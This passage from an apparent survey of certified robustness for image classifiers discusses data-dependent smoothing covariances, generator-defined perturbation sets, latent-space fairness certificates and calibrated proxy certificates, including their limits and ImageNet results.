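The proof computes the noise's shape from the neighbours of the original image x and keeps that shape when the image changes to z, a condition that Niazi and colleagues state explicitly. Keeping the shape fixed avoids the problem that Súkeník and colleagues found, but the guarantee then covers a classifier that cannot be run on z alone. A deployed system receives only z, so it will compute the noise's shape from the neighbours of z instead.

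The covariance depends only on which 500 images are nearest. If x and z have the same 500 neighbours, their noise has the same shape and the guarantee for x also applies to z. But in a large dataset, the 500th and 501st nearest images are usually almost equally far away, so a tiny change to x can swap them.

Once the neighbours differ, the two sets of noisy copies generally lie in different 500-dimensional flat surfaces, so they have essentially no overlap. Real networks may well behave similarly on both sets, but the certificate can't use votes on one to guarantee anything about votes on the other.

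One sound alternative would be to use the same covariance for every image. Another would be to choose from a few fixed covariances and certify that choice, much as Sun and colleagues certify the choice of σ. Either would describe the neighbourhood of a particular image less closely.

The method is currently best suited to testing a model before deployment, when the tester has the original images and wants to know how stable the predictions are under natural variation. It doesn't protect a system against someone who can edit the pixels. It is also fairly slow. With the software used in the experiments, certifying one CelebA image using only 130 noisy copies took between about 20 seconds and 4 minutes, and most of the variation in time came from the search for neighbours.

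### Changes produced by a generator

A flat ellipsoid is a poor description of changes such as fog or a moving light source, which follow curved paths through the space of images. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn such changes from pairs of images, for example the same scene under two kinds of lighting. They train a generator g that takes an original image x and a short vector z and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is

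{ g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

Adding noise to z and taking a vote then certifies the prediction for every image in the set, much as Zhang and colleagues do for generated images.

If real fog looks slightly different from generated fog, the photograph lies outside the set, and even that small difference may change a fragile classifier's answer. Wong and Kolter therefore check how closely the learned set reproduces real altered images that were not used to train the generator. The size ε, like any latent radius, can't be interpreted on its own. If the vote adds noise to z while holding x fixed, computing it requires the original image, which a deployed system may not have.

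Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to fairness in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*. They treat two faces as similar if a limited move in a generator's latent space, along a direction that represents a sensitive attribute such as skin tone, turns one into the other. They certify that the classifier gives similar faces the same answer. A pixel ball would be unsuitable because changing someone's skin tone alters many pixels by a large amount. But the guarantee depends on the generator's direction changing skin tone and little else. If the direction also changes apparent age, the certificate covers a different set of faces from the one intended.

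Generated sets are useful when one can name the change and collect examples of it. Like the ellipsoids of Niazi and colleagues, they do not protect against arbitrary pixel changes.

### Guarantees that hold on average

A method can also use the data to limit how often a guarantee fails. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) keeps the ordinary ℓ₂ ball but allows some false approvals, in which the system accepts an altered input whose prediction differs from the original's. The method keeps the average rate of false approvals over future inputs at or below a chosen level α.

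It replaces the compute-intensive certificate with a simple test called a proxy, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. One version sets the threshold by running ordinary randomized smoothing on unlabeled calibration images. It counts an error whenever the proxy accepts an image that smoothing can't certify, and raises the threshold until there are few enough errors.

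The calibration images are clean but future inputs may not be, so the calibration has to allow for attacks. In one version, it aims for a lower rate,

Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ),

where r is the size of the attack. For α = 5 percent, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7 percent. With 999 calibration images, the proxy could make at most 26 errors.

The table gives the ImageNet results at those settings. The share certified includes images that the network classifies incorrectly.

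| Method | Share certified | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The proxy needs one run, and the other 50 choose the predicted class. The proxy's reported error rate was 2.29 percent. The combined method certifies slightly more images than randomized smoothing because the proxy accepts some that smoothing can't certify. LipNeXt correctly classifies and certifies 41.2 percent of ImageNet images at almost the same radius. Its certificates need only a single run and permit no errors.

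The 5 percent limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs, so the error rate among accepted inputs can be higher. If the proxy accepts 56 percent of inputs and 5 percent of all inputs are false approvals, about 9 percent of the acceptances are wrong. The errors may also be concentrated in one group. If 1 percent of a car's camera images show a cyclist, the system could wrongly approve every one of them and stay within the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold for each input, class or subgroup. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with a particular set can exceed 5 percent.

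The method assumes that the original images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The attacker can make the worst possible change to each image within the ball, but cannot choose which images arrive. Someone who can search for an original image on which the proxy fails, and then submit it repeatedly, breaks this assumption. The method therefore suits a service that handles many ordinary inputs and can accept a known rate of mistakes. A system that must withstand a targeted attack needs a certificate for each input.
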